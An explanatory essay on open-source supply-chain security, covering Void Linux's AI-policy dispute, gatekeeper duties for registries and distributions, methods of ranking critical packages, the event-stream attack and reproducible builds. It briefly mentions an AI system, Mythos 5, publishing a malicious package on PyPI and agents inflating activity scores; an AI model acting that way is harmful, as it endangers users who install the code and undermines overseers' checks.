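In September 2026, Andrea Brancaleoni was preparing Void's upgrade to a new version of the programming language Go and posted an analysis of the packages that the upgrade would affect. When a member of the core team asked how he had prepared it, he said he had used an AI agent, according to *113 пакетов в Void Linux остались без сопровождения* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site. The core team member did not want to read through generated text and quoted the rule. Brancaleoni replied that the text was easy to understand and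 that he vouched for it. The core team member answered that this made no difference, because the rule concerned where the text came from.

Brancaleoni responded with a thumbs-up and gave up all 113 packages he looked after. Linuxiac's *113 Void Linux Packages Orphaned Following AI Policy Dispute* (2026) reports that they included Kubernetes and Docker's command-line program, which many companies use to run their servers. The packages stayed in the collection as "orphaned", meaning they had no designated maintainer and anyone could take them over. Users lost no software that day, but until someone took over a package, nobody in particular was responsible for noticing when it needed a security update.

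Void's core team had a reasonable complaint, since reading a long generated analysis may take more time than its author spent writing it. But the project enforced its rule against a known volunteer who answered truthfully, and did so over an analysis, not code that users would run. The rule did not affect whether the developers of Docker or Kubernetes used agents.

Permissive rules can drive people away as well. In *Exit Music for a Film*, Bassi (2026) describes how a year of disputes over AI policy wore him down as a developer of GNOME, a Linux desktop environment. In *Debian and the sirens*, Joey (2026), who left Debian twelve years ago, writes that its vote would make him leave soon if he were still a member. A project seems likely to lose some volunteers over a rule about authorship, whether the rule is permissive or strict.

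### The case for a check at the gate

A distributor can compare Pleat's artifact with its source, or hold a release back while somebody examines it, without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote the code. These checks cover a stranger's pull request, the maintainer's own work with an agent, and a release from a stolen account. Promises from contributors cover only the first two, and only if the contributors keep them.

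There are also few distributors. Agents' commits appeared in more than 300,000 projects over a few months, whereas a dozen or so registries and curated collections distribute a very large share of the components that developers install. Persuading a dozen organisations to adopt a check is difficult, but much more feasible than persuading hundreds of thousands of projects.

In a 1986 article, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examined when to give such a duty to gatekeepers, private parties who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. A pharmacist, for example, can turn away a forged prescription. Kraakman argued that a gatekeeper duty is likely to succeed under four conditions. Distributors meet some of these conditions better than others.

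- *Ordinary penalties do not deter serious misconduct.* This fits hostile code well. The attacker may be anonymous or abroad, and blocking an account achieves little if an agent can open another. It fits careless contributors less well, because many of them care about their reputations.
- *Gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to act.* Registries already remove malware, partly because users would otherwise stop trusting them. But most users pay a registry nothing, and the registry does not bear most of the losses when a bad release spreads, so it probably does less than users would want.
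- *Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer would prefer to go elsewhere.* npm can stop a release from reaching everyone who installs through npm. Debian can do the same for Debian's users, but they may have other ways to get the software.
- *Legal rules can lead gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.* Here the argument is weakest. A computer can compare two files cheaply. Finding a subtle backdoor in competent code may take an expert days, and the expert may still miss it.

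Kraakman's conditions therefore provide more support for a duty to run specific checks than for a general duty to keep bad code out. A distributor that had to guarantee the safety of everything it served would probably refuse most packages or stop operating.

Guido Calabresi's work on accident law leads to a similar conclusion by comparing costs. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, even if that party was not at fault. A duty to check code differs from liability for an accident, but the comparison is still useful.

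If 5,000 companies used Pleat and each needed two hours to compare release 2.4.1 with its source, they would spend 10,000 hours in total on the same check. If npm did the check once in 50 hours and published the result, it would save 9,950 hours overall. These figures are invented, but the saving is large whenever many users would otherwise repeat a check.

Pleat's maintainer could do the comparison even faster, perhaps in an hour, but her result is of little use if someone has stolen her account or if she is the attacker. To guard against that risk, the comparison has to be done by whoever can do it with the least effort, excluding the person who published the release.

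By Calabresi's reasoning, the person who operates the agent should be responsible for catching ordinary bugs. The operator can have the agent run Pleat's tests before it submits a patch, which takes a few minutes of computing time and saves the maintainer from reading a broken one. Oversight by the distributor becomes relevant when the operator is hostile, careless or impossible to identify.

Calabresi suggested that when nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily pay others to reduce the risk. Companies that sell products containing Pleat could use their revenue to fund its maintainer or a distributor's reviewers. Volunteers don't have that option, and they can quit if the burden of a duty falls on them.

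### What counts against it

A distributor sees a release only after the maintainer has merged the code and perhaps built other work on it. Four bad lines are harder to remove from a finished release that also contains an urgent security fix than to reject in a pull request. This is a good reason to keep reviewing contributions, but a later check is still useful because most users haven't installed the release yet. Some attacks, such as the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI, can't be caught any earlier.

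Packagers also know less about the code than its authors. A packager who looks after dozens of components cannot know Pleat's decompression routine as well as the woman who wrote it, and may not be able to tell whether a subtle change to it is correct. The packager can still notice that an archive contains a file missing from the repository, or that a compression library has started to open network connections. Packagers also have knowledge of their own. In *What is the added value of a Linux distribution*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, taladar (2026) argues that packagers do valuable testing on a wider range of systems when upstream projects neglect bugs in their dependencies. This is one person's experience, but a project's authors are often badly placed to do such testing. The objection still holds for a well-hidden flaw in the routine itself.

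The burden on volunteers may be the most serious practical difficulty. Debian 13 has 69,830 packages, or about 67 for each developer who could vote in August. The real workload is lower, because several packages often come from the same source and people without a vote also maintain some. Even so, asking these people to read every upstream change would be unreasonable. When Brancaleoni left over one disagreement, 113 packages lost their maintainer, and a burdensome new duty could do much more damage. Any workable version would have to concentrate on a few components, automate routine comparisons and pay experts to read the rest.

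Users can also avoid a distributor's gate by getting the software elsewhere. If Debian holds Pleat back, a developer can get it from npm or GitHub. Some of these alternatives may be maintained with less care. According to taladar, projects that ship only in formats that bundle all dependencies, such as Docker images, are particularly prone to ignore vulnerabilities in those dependencies. Joey describes Debian as almost unable to package modern dependency trees. If he is right, many developers will bypass it because it lacks what they need, and a stricter gate would send more of them elsewhere. Registries are harder to avoid because package managers fetch packages from them by default, including transitive dependencies.

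That makes a registry's gate more effective but also gives the registry more power. A few organisations could decide which software most developers can conveniently install, and they might not always do so for security reasons. Codeberg's members voted to exclude a class of projects because of how people make them. Someone could approve of that decision and still not want every large host or registry to make similar ones in the name of safety.

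Registries already have some of this power, since they can remove any package they serve. A formal duty could limit how they use it by specifying which checks they may apply, requiring them to give reasons and letting publishers appeal. Holding a release for a few days is also less intrusive than refusing it.

The worry about power grows as the worry about bypassing shrinks, because a distributor has more control over publishing when its checks are harder to avoid. Bypassing is the greater worry for Debian, and power is the greater worry for npm.

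### Five candidates for the job

The table compares the parties who could oversee a change on its way to users. The entries are judgements about the typical case, and individual organisations differ a lot.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the code | Power to stop it | Incentive | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer or operator | Can have a full record of the instructions and the agent's work | Can block its own agent, but nobody else's | Reputation and possible liability for a known company; none for a hostile operator | Large at AI companies; varies among operators |
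| Maintainer | Usually the best of the five | Can refuse a contribution, but not a release from her stolen account | Cares about the project, but bears few of its users' losses | Often one person or a few volunteers |
| Registry | Little beyond the uploaded file and its record | Can withhold a release from everyone who installs through it | Needs users' trust, but most pay nothing | Good for automated checks, poor for human reading |
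| Distribution | Some, especially of how components work together | Can hold a release back from its own users | Reputation for stability | Packagers' time, much of it unpaid |
| Integrator | Knows its own product, but often not its transitive dependencies | Can keep a release out of its own product | Customers and, increasingly, legal duties | From a large security team to nobody |

An AI company that monitors its agents may be able to stop a bad change before a maintainer has to read it. Distributors can't rely on this, because people can run openly available models without any monitoring, and a release doesn't show whether the agent that worked on it was monitored. The maintainer is still the best person to judge whether Pleat's fix is correct, so a distributor's check would supplement her review.

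Among the distributors, a registry has the most power over a release but knows the least about the code, so it is best suited to automated checks that apply to every package in the same way. A distribution is better placed to have a person look at a release, but it can do this for only a small fraction of its packages, and somebody would first have to decide whether to include Pleat.

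## Which dependencies are critical, and who decides?

No registry could have people read everything it serves. npm alone has about 5.7 million packages, and one person working full-time would need roughly 3,200 years to spend an hour on one release of each. The same review of a thousand packages would take about seven months.

Choosing a thousand packages makes sense only if they matter much more than the rest, and they seem to. Nesbitt, who counted the AI-marked commits in critical packages, also runs Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source packages and the software that uses them. Open Source Security's *Peeling Back the Layers of Open Source with Ecosyste.ms* reports his finding that fewer than a thousand packages often account for 80 per cent of a registry's downloads or dependent repositories, even when the registry has over a million packages.

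*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) found a similar pattern in PyPI. It modelled how better or worse maintenance of one package would affect all the packages that depend on it, and traced about 80 per cent of the total effect to 730 of 718,750 packages. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) found that testing frameworks and general utility libraries dominate the centre of the network in Java's Maven Central. The study built its sample outwards from the 5,000 most-used components, so the network was bound to look concentrated, but the finding suggests that many critical packages are rather mundane.

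A short list of packages can therefore cover most use. There are at least four ways to draw one up, and they produce different lists.

### Counting users

npm, which GitHub runs, uses fixed thresholds. According to GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA*, a package is high-impact if it has more than a million downloads a week or more than 500 *dependents*, meaning packages that need it.

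RubyGems counts all downloads since a package first appeared. *Requiring MFA on popular gem maintainers* (Shen, 2022) set the threshold for required MFA at 180 million downloads, with reminders to maintainers from 165 million, and RubyGems' *How to use multi-factor authentication with gem CLI* still gives the same threshold. Because the total never falls, an old package still qualifies after its users have left. A new package with a million downloads a week would be about to qualify on npm, but would need almost three and a half years to reach 180 million.

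In 2022, PyPI designated as "critical" any project in the top 1 per cent by downloads over the previous six months, which covered more than 3,500 projects (PyPI, 2022). It recalculated the list daily, but a project that got onto it stayed there permanently and could not opt out. Because the threshold is relative, the list grows with the registry, even if the number of projects people rely on does not. At PyPI's present size, 1 per cent would be about 9,300 projects.

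### Tracing the dependency graph

The number of direct dependents can understate a package's reach. In *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor*, Pfeiffer found that only 1,038 Maven packages, about 0.5 per cent, directly required hamcrest-core, part of a Java testing library. When he included packages that needed it through one or two others, the share rose to 34 per cent.

Pfeiffer ranked packages with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Each package passes most of its score to the packages it requires, so a package ranks highly if many others require it or if a few very important ones do.

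Tsakpinis and colleagues use a simpler calculation:

impact of a package = change in its maintenance score × number of packages that need it

The second number includes transitive dependents and the package itself. The maintenance score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects activity on GitHub over the past 90 days. Suppose Pleat has a score of 4 and the second number is 1,000. Raising its score to 10 would have an impact of 6 × 1,000 = 6,000, and letting it fall to 0 would have an impact of −4,000. Dividing Pleat's impact by the total for all packages gives its share.

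Tsakpinis and colleagues wanted to know where financial and other support would do the most good. Their measure is less suitable for deciding where to look for hostile code, because an attacker would care only about how many other packages depend on a package. In their model, a package that already scores 0 cannot get any worse, so further neglect has no impact even if 100,000 packages depend on it.

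The results show how much good selection matters. The 97 packages in an Ecosyste.ms fund, which uses dependency data to choose recipients, accounted for 25.9 per cent of the possible improvement. The 20,433 packages whose owners had received at least one donation through GitHub Sponsors accounted for only slightly more, 27.9 per cent.

### Scoring a project's activity

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, combines ten signals into one number. The formula in OpenSSF's *Criticality Score*, which the programmer Rob Pike devised, is:

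C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ [αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))]

*C* is the project's score, which is meant to run from 0 (least critical) to 1 (most critical), and Σ sums over all ten signals. For each signal *i*, *Sᵢ* is the project's value, *αᵢ* is the weight, and *Tᵢ* is the threshold at which the signal counts in full. The table shows the calculation for Pleat, with invented values.

| Signal | Weight α | Threshold T | Pleat's value S | Contribution |
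|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since the project began | 1 | 120 | 120 | 1.000 |
| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 | 2 | −0.229 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 12 | 0.602 |
| Organisations they belong to | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.458 |
| Commits per week, over a year | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.059 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 2 | 0.167 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 4 | 0.094 |
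| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 6 | 0.114 |
| Comments per issue in 90 days | 1 | 15 | 2 | 0.396 |
| Mentions in other projects' commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 1.298 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | | | **3.959** |

Pleat's score is 3.959 / 8.5, or about 0.47. Kubernetes, a very large project for running software across many machines, scores 0.99. (The worked example in the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* adds the same weights up to 9.5 by mistake. Its sample project should score 0.941, not 0.841.)

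The logarithms keep one very large value from dominating the score, but they also make the score insensitive to how many people use a project. If Pleat's mentions rose a hundredfold, to 500,000, its score would rise only to 0.55. If it instead grew to 4,000 contributors, its score would reach 0.62. An AI agent that made 50 commits a week could raise the score to 0.53 even if Pleat gained no users.

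The last signal is only a stand-in for dependents. OpenSSF chose it because it also works for languages such as C that lack a standard record of dependencies. Pfeiffer points out that the signal gives false results for projects whose names are common words. The OpenSSF formula also gives projects with more contributors a higher score, whereas Pfeiffer thinks having few developers should make a project more critical, because losing one person could then endanger it.

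### Asking what the software does

The US government took a different approach in Executive Order 14028, issued in May 2021. The order told NIST, the US standards agency, to define "critical software" and told CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to list the categories and products that fit. As NIST's *Critical Software Definition* (2021) explains, the definition had to reflect:

- the privilege or access that the software needs to function;
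- its integration and dependencies with other software;
- its direct access to networks and computing resources;
- whether it performs a function critical to trust;
- the potential for harm if someone compromises it.

By these criteria, a program that checks passwords could be critical even if hardly anyone uses it. However, NIST noted in October 2021 that the definition applies only to how the government manages software, so it gives Pleat's maintainer no duties. The EU has its own power to assess dependencies across the Union.

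### One library, four answers

six is a small Python library that helps the same code run on both Python 2 and Python 3. The table applies each method to it, using Pfeiffer's figures from when PyPI had about 232,000 packages.

| Method | Result for six | Is it critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage threshold | 5,014 direct dependents, ten times npm's threshold | Yes |
| Position in the graph | Second-highest PageRank in PyPI | Yes, near the top |
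| Criticality Score | 0.57, when the average in Pfeiffer's results was 0.58 | Unremarkable |
| Function | No special privileges, network access or security role | Probably not on its own |

The score of 0.57 may be too high, since "six" is a common word. Judging six by its function also makes it look safer than it is, because although it needs no special privileges, a malicious version would run with the privileges of whatever program loaded it.

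Such disagreements are common. Pfeiffer found essentially no correlation between PageRank and the Criticality Score in 92 cases (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). He compared only packages that already ranked near the top, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but Plate (2022), in *Apples and apples?*, found a similar mismatch with other data. Plate computed Criticality Scores for 1,342 packages from Census II, a study of the components that security companies had found in real applications. The scores averaged only 0.45, and few of the packages' projects were among the 200 highest-scoring in each language.

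Plate also notes that public data cannot show which packages companies use in their private code. Even a perfect graph of open-source software would miss those companies, but scans of real applications find some of them.

For a distributor worried about a malicious release, position in the dependency graph seems the best place to start, because it most closely tracks how many systems the release could reach. But a registry's graph usually covers only one language. Python itself needs C libraries such as OpenSSL, as Pfeiffer points out, and PyPI's records don't include these dependencies. Pleat and the backdoored xz are C libraries too. A distribution such as Debian records dependencies across languages, so it could spot such a library more easily than PyPI could.

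### What the registries have done with their lists

So far the registries have mostly used these lists to protect accounts. According to Nesbitt's survey of registries' login rules, npm began requiring two-factor login in February 2022 for maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents. It extended the rule to the top 500 in May and to all high-impact packages later that year. PyPI offered each maintainer of a critical project two free hardware keys from a supply of 4,000 that Google provided.

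PyPI (2023) then dropped the distinction between critical projects and the rest, and announced that everyone who maintained a project would need two-factor login by the end of the year. PyPI reasoned that an attacker can do more damage through a popular package, but that even a little-used package, once compromised, is enough to take over someone's computer. By then PyPI also had funding for a security engineer and more confidence in its login system.

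This is a good argument for making quick checks universal, but it doesn't work for slow ones. A maintainer can set up two-factor login in minutes, whereas an expert may need days to read a release, so a registry would still need a list to decide which releases the expert should read.

In June 2026 npm added another protection for the accounts behind its most widely used packages. If such an account changes its email address or uses a recovery code for two-factor login, npm makes it read-only for 72 hours and sends a warning to the old address. According to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts*, the account cannot publish packages or manage access tokens during that time, though everyone can still install its existing packages. The restriction then ends automatically.

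The lock targets thieves who take over an account, change the email address, create a new token and publish malware. It gives the real owner three days to notice. But if she misses the warning, the thief can publish once the lock ends, and a thief who steals a working token without changing anything doesn't trigger the lock. A maintainer who has lost her phone may also have to hold back an urgent fix for three days.

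Neither two-factor login nor the lock involves anyone looking at the code. If Pleat's maintainer merged a harmful change from an AI agent and published it from her own account, both would let it through.

### Packages that a list gets wrong

Download counts include a lot of automated activity. Continuous integration (CI) systems, which automatically build and test code, often reinstall the same packages every time they run. Nesbitt describes this as "CI runners reinstalling the world". In Tsakpinis and colleagues' data, the correlation between downloads and PageRank was only 0.31.

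Ecosyste.ms' *Critical Open Source Packages* includes two NuGet packages, "or" and "not", that have more than 8 billion downloads each, but it shows no dependents for either. Although developers are unlikely to have chosen them that often, whoever controls "or" could still put code on the machines that keep fetching it, so a registry shouldn't ignore such packages.

Some developers want people to stop using packages that have been designated critical. In *A defunct project of mine has been categorized as "critical"*, a developer was puzzled that PyPI had listed his old lockfile package, whose instructions already told people to use something else. The package was still getting about 10 million downloads a month, and other packages depended on it. PyPI was arguably right to include it, since an attacker who took it over could have reached all those users.

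Measures of past use will not select new packages, because these have no downloads or dependents. In 2018 an attacker exploited this gap through event-stream, an npm package with almost 2 million downloads a week. Its original author had stopped maintaining it and handed it to a volunteer who offered to help, as Synopsys recounts. On 9 September the new maintainer released a version that required another package, flatmap-stream, which had no downloads until then. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, the attacker had made flatmap-stream specifically for the attack.

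The hostile code was encrypted in a flatmap-stream file that looked like test data. As npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains, it activated only when developers at Copay, which made a Bitcoin wallet, built their application. It altered the wallet to steal the keys of customers with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay shipped the code in several versions of the wallet. Nobody noticed for about two and a half months, until a user reported the strange dependency, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*.

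Under npm's current rule, event-stream would count as high-impact but flatmap-stream would not. Two-factor login would not have helped, because the attacker was event-stream's legitimate maintainer. A reviewer who read only the changes to event-stream would have seen a new dependency but not the malicious code inside it.

A distributor could close this gap by also designating as critical everything that a critical package requires, as soon as it is added. flatmap-stream would then have needed a review before npm served the event-stream release that required it. The list would grow (express would bring in 67 other packages), but many critical packages are small and require few others or none.

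It still would not cover a new package that people install directly. Nothing depended on the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI, so only a check on every upload could have stopped it beforehand. Distributions can be more selective. In a reader's comment on LWN, *"Critical" projects and volunteer maintainers*, atnot (2022) writes that they usually want a package, or something that depends on it, to be fairly old and popular before they accept it. But atnot argues that packages become popular because people can easily install them somewhere else.

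### Critical packages with nobody in charge

A duty to answer questions about a release, or to approve it within a certain time, needs a person to carry it out. Nesbitt checked 5,874 repositories behind 8,606 critical packages in sixteen registries. He found that:

- 48.8 per cent were active, with regular commits by people or a release in the past year;
- 20.2 per cent were dormant, with little development but some sign of life from a person who could make changes;
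- 12.1 per cent were dead, because the owner had archived them or because people had sent reports or pull requests and nobody in charge had responded;
- 18.9 per cent were unknown, because nobody had sent anything that needed a response.

Of the packages with dead or dormant repositories, 1,414 had only one account that could publish a release.

These categories are better than those a simple measure of recent activity would give. The small Python libraries six and idna score 0 for maintenance in Tsakpinis and colleagues' data, but Nesbitt considers them finished rather than abandoned. Tsakpinis and colleagues also report that 42.6 per cent of their 730 packages have a single maintainer. That figure may be too high, because they counted one maintainer for any repository owned by an individual, even if several people work on it.

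An unmaintained package is fairly safe from hostile changes as long as nobody can publish a new version. The danger comes when somebody takes it over, as happened with event-stream, so a registry might reasonably examine the first release from a new publisher after a long gap in releases. This would require nothing from the old maintainer.

Nesbitt found 110 published security warnings about critical packages for which no fixed version existed, and he expects more as AI tools make flaws easier to find. Debian's packagers can add a fix to their own copy without waiting for the upstream project. On npm, anyone can write a fix, but only someone with publishing rights can release it under the package's name.

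### Should popularity create duties?

In July 2022 PyPI told the Python developer Armin Ronacher that he had created a critical package. He responded in *Congratulations* that he had never chosen to do so. Other people had decided to use his work, and now PyPI wanted some control over it. He thought two-factor login was sensible, but he worried that PyPI, having labelled some packages critical, could later ask more of their maintainers. He imagined compulsory signing, deadlines for answering security reports, or PyPI taking over a package whose author didn't respond.

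The maintainer of atomicwrites also objected. To get rid of the label, he deleted his package from PyPI and uploaded it again, which broke software that needed the older versions. PyPI eventually restored them, according to the podcast Talk Python.

OpenSSF defended PyPI but agreed that the burden on maintainers was a legitimate concern, especially since users rarely pay them. It said registries started with popular packages partly to limit their own work, because someone has to help every maintainer who gets locked out. PyPI later disputed that these measures mainly benefit companies. A company can often hire people to check its dependencies and clean up after an attack, whereas an individual developer has to do both alone. PyPI's volunteers also have to deal with compromised accounts.

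PyPI extended two-factor login to all maintainers, which removed the unequal treatment Ronacher had complained about. His worry about further duties remains, and it is more serious for checks that take hours instead of minutes. If designation required Pleat's maintainer to write a report on each release, she might reasonably stop making releases.

Ronacher himself proposed that registries do little more than keep published files unchanged, and that users do the vetting. He pointed to cargo-vet, a Mozilla tool that lets users of Rust packages examine particular versions and share their conclusions. In his view "people don't matter, the code does", because a trustworthy maintainer can still publish something bad. This approach puts more of the work on companies that profit from the packages, though an individual developer would have to rely on whichever reviews those companies chose to do and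 publish.

His objection is much weaker if designation creates duties for the distributor. npm could compare every release of a high-impact package with its source without asking the maintainer to do anything. Making *staged publishing*, npm's optional holding area, compulsory would still take some of the maintainer's time. If a package's only publisher has gone, only the distributor could carry out any duties.

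## What does a reproducible build prove?

A distributor can't check Pleat's compiled artifact against its source just by reading both, so the usual solution is to build the source again on another machine and compare the two artifacts. If they match, the distributor can tell which source they came from without reading the machine instructions.

This works only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that anyone who repeats it from the same source, in the same environment and with the same instructions, gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Making builds reproducible can take a lot of work. Levsen (2026) reports in *reproduce.debian.net* that Debian's contributors and their allies have fixed 4,347 bugs that prevented it.

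### How a rebuild works

The rebuilder first fixes the inputs. For Pleat, these are the exact source of version 2.4.1, the versions of the compiler and of every other tool and library that the build uses, the settings, and the commands. The packager or the upstream project then has to remove whatever would still vary between builds:

- *Timestamps.* A compiler may write the current time into the program. Many tools will use a fixed time instead, such as that of the last change to the source.
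- *File order.* An archiving program may pack files in whatever order the disk returns them, so the build has to sort them first.
- *Paths.* Debugging information may include the folder where the build took place, such as a developer's home directory. Compilers have an option to leave it out.
- *Random values.* Some tools give each build a random identifier. They can calculate one from the contents instead.

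Timestamps are the most common cause of differences between builds on Levsen's list. Other causes are harder to spot. Matthew Suozzo, of Google's open-source security team, warns that a build may adapt to the number of processor cores, so a machine with more cores can produce a different file.

The rebuilder then runs the build and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the published file. A mismatch does not show whether the difference is a date or a backdoor, but a program called diffoscope can open both files and list the differences.

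Suppose Debian publishes Pleat 2.4.1 with a hash that begins 9f3c, and three independent groups rebuild it. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Debian | Group A | Group B | Group C | What to infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9f3c | 9f3c | 9f3c | 41d7 | Debian's build machine probably added nothing. C should find out why its result differs. |
| 9f3c | 41d7 | 41d7 | 41d7 | Something happened only in Debian's build, and somebody should investigate it urgently. |
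| 9f3c | 41d7 | 7b02 | e5a8 | The build is not reproducible, so the hashes say nothing either way about tampering. |

In the first case, someone who had tampered with Debian's build machine would also have needed to make the same change on A's and B's machines, or in something all three use. C's result doesn't cancel that evidence, because C may have used a slightly different environment, or an intruder may have altered C's machine. A different environment is the better first guess, since the ecosyste.ms description of rebuilderd, a widely used rebuilding program, says a failed rebuild is more likely to come from an inconsistent build process than from an attack.

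Something like this happened in May 2026 with grep, a text-search tool. Arch Linux's rebuilder reproduced the package, but one run by a volunteer called cen did not. The build fetches translations from the internet (Reproducible Builds, 2026), so the result can depend on when it runs. cen suggested periodically rebuilding packages that have already passed, which would catch builds that match only for a short time.

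### Asking several rebuilders to agree

*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) announces an experimental tool that lets users require this comparison before apt, Debian's package installer, installs a package. The user chooses which rebuilders to trust and how many of them must confirm the package.

Some invented numbers show the benefit. Suppose an intruder has altered Debian's copy of Pleat, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the same intruder controls any given rebuilder. A user who relies on one rebuilder has a 1 per cent chance of getting a false confirmation. If the user has three and requires two to agree, the chance is:

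3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent

Requiring all three would reduce it to one in a million, but it would also block more legitimate updates. If each rebuilder fails for harmless reasons 3 per cent of the time, the two-out-of-three rule lets through 99.7 per cent of legitimate updates, and the stricter rule only 91.3 per cent. A user who often has to override the rule will probably stop paying attention to it.

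The calculation assumes that the rebuilders are independent. The instructions for *repro-threshold 0.1.0* describe this as trusting that no group large enough to meet the threshold will collude. But rebuilders can also make the same mistake without colluding. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora, all running rebuilderd. The Debian rebuilders also install the same compilers from Debian's archive.

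Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of having compromised one of these shared tools. The risk of a false confirmation is then at least 0.1 per cent, more than three times the figure above, and adding more rebuilders with the same tools won't reduce it. Writing a second rebuilding program might do more good than opening a seventh service. Extra services still help against the more ordinary danger that one operator is dishonest or has been hacked, and Levsen asks people to set them up so that users don't have to trust him.

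### Debian's decision of May 2026

Debian had recommended reproducible builds since 2017, and in May 2026 it started to enforce them at one point in its release process. Packagers upload new versions to a collection called *unstable*, and a program later moves them to *testing*, which eventually becomes the next stable release. Gevers announced on 10 May, in *bits from the release team*, that on 9 May this program had begun to block new packages that fail to reproduce and packages already in testing whose latest version no longer reproduces.

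If Pleat 2.4.0 reproduced and 2.4.1 does not, testing therefore keeps 2.4.0, including its crash, until somebody fixes the build or the release team allows an exception. A package that has never reproduced can stay in testing and continue to receive updates. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* and Heise's *Debian 14* describe reproducibility as mandatory, which slightly overstates the rule for packages that have never reproduced. Levsen explains that the release team wants every package to reproduce but does not yet remove packages for old failures.

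The results come from reproduce.debian.net, which uses rebuilderd. When Debian's build machine first builds a package, it writes a *.buildinfo* file that records the environment, including the versions of the installed tools. The rebuilder recreates that environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the file that Debian actually distributes. Levsen gave these results in May 2026:

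| Collection | Packages | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 14 (in testing) | For any processor type | 98.3% | 419 |
| Debian 14 (in testing) | For 64-bit Intel and AMD | 97.2% | 512 |
| Debian 14 (in testing) | For 64-bit ARM | 97.7% | 408 |
| Debian 14 (in testing) | For 64-bit RISC-V | 91.6% | 338 |
| Debian 13 (stable) | For any processor type | 91.7% | 2,001 |
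| Debian 13 (stable) | For 64-bit Intel and AMD | 95.6% | 803 |
| Debian 13 security updates | For any processor type | 82.9% | 17 |
| Debian 13 security updates | For 64-bit Intel and AMD | 82.7% | 15 |

The security updates have the lowest rates in the table, which is unfortunate because people install them in a hurry. Those two figures cover only a few packages, though, so fixing a handful would change the rates a lot.

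Gevers added in a follow-up message that a packager who can't fix a build can ask the release team for an exception and explain why. The team can also exempt whole categories of packages, as it has for the special packages that Debian's installer uses, and can ignore results for particular processor types. Levsen regards reaching 100 per cent reproducibility as a political rather than technical decision, and proposes it as the goal for Debian 15.

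Some developers call the new test easy because the rebuilder copies Debian's own build environment. An older Debian service is more demanding: it builds each package twice and deliberately varies the conditions, which exposes weaknesses that the new test can miss. Gevers answers that users need to know whether the files they install can be rebuilt, and that only the new test checks this. His answer is convincing about tampering, because two matching builds on a test server would not reveal an intruder on the machine that makes Debian's official packages.

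The critics still have a point, because a match does not rule out a compromised build tool. The rebuilder takes the list of tools from Debian and the tools themselves from Debian's archive. If an attacker had slipped a malicious compiler into the archive, the rebuilder would install it, the compiler would alter Pleat in the same way again, and the rebuilder would report a match.

### Collections that build centrally, and registries that don't

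NixOS has also reached a high rate, with more than 90 per cent of its roughly 80,000 packages reproducible, according to *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026). Each package's recipe already specifies its build environment in detail, so a rebuilder has little to guess. Malka and Engelen's monitoring system, also called Lila, collects signed results from people who build NixOS packages on their own machines, and had received over 150,000 reports by the time they wrote. The builders are independent, but they all report to one central server, which Malka and Engelen acknowledge is a limitation.

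Since version 1.21, released in 2023, the developers of the Go programming language have designed its compiler and tools so that the result of building them does not depend on the build machine's operating system or on which earlier Go compiler is used to start the build. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that the published tools are checked against independent rebuilds. This work covers only Go's own tools, not the roughly two million modules that Go programmers can download.

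Packages on registries are harder to reproduce because maintainers build them wherever and however they like. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems automatically. Their program looked for the right source and tools, ran the standard build commands and compared the results. It accepted a match if the code was the same, even if the files differed in compression, documentation or certain kinds of metadata. The table shows the results for packages without a signed record of their origin. The last column is the product of the two before it.

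| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Matches among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The program didn't try any package's custom build steps, so a rebuilder that did could reproduce more packages. But the experiment left out packages with no link to a public repository, so the rates for whole registries would be lower. Rust does well partly because its packages usually contain source code and record the commit they came from.

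Solarin and colleagues also investigated why 134 packages did not match exactly. The most common cause was a different version of a build tool. For example, the Python package tidesurf was built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which generates C code, but the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated slightly different code. Other projects' automated release processes had edited the source or added files just before publishing. Diagnosing each package in a first sample took people 30 to 60 minutes, so the researchers used an AI coding agent for these 134. The agent proposed a cause, corrected it and rebuilt the package to see whether the match improved. A second agent reviewed each conclusion.

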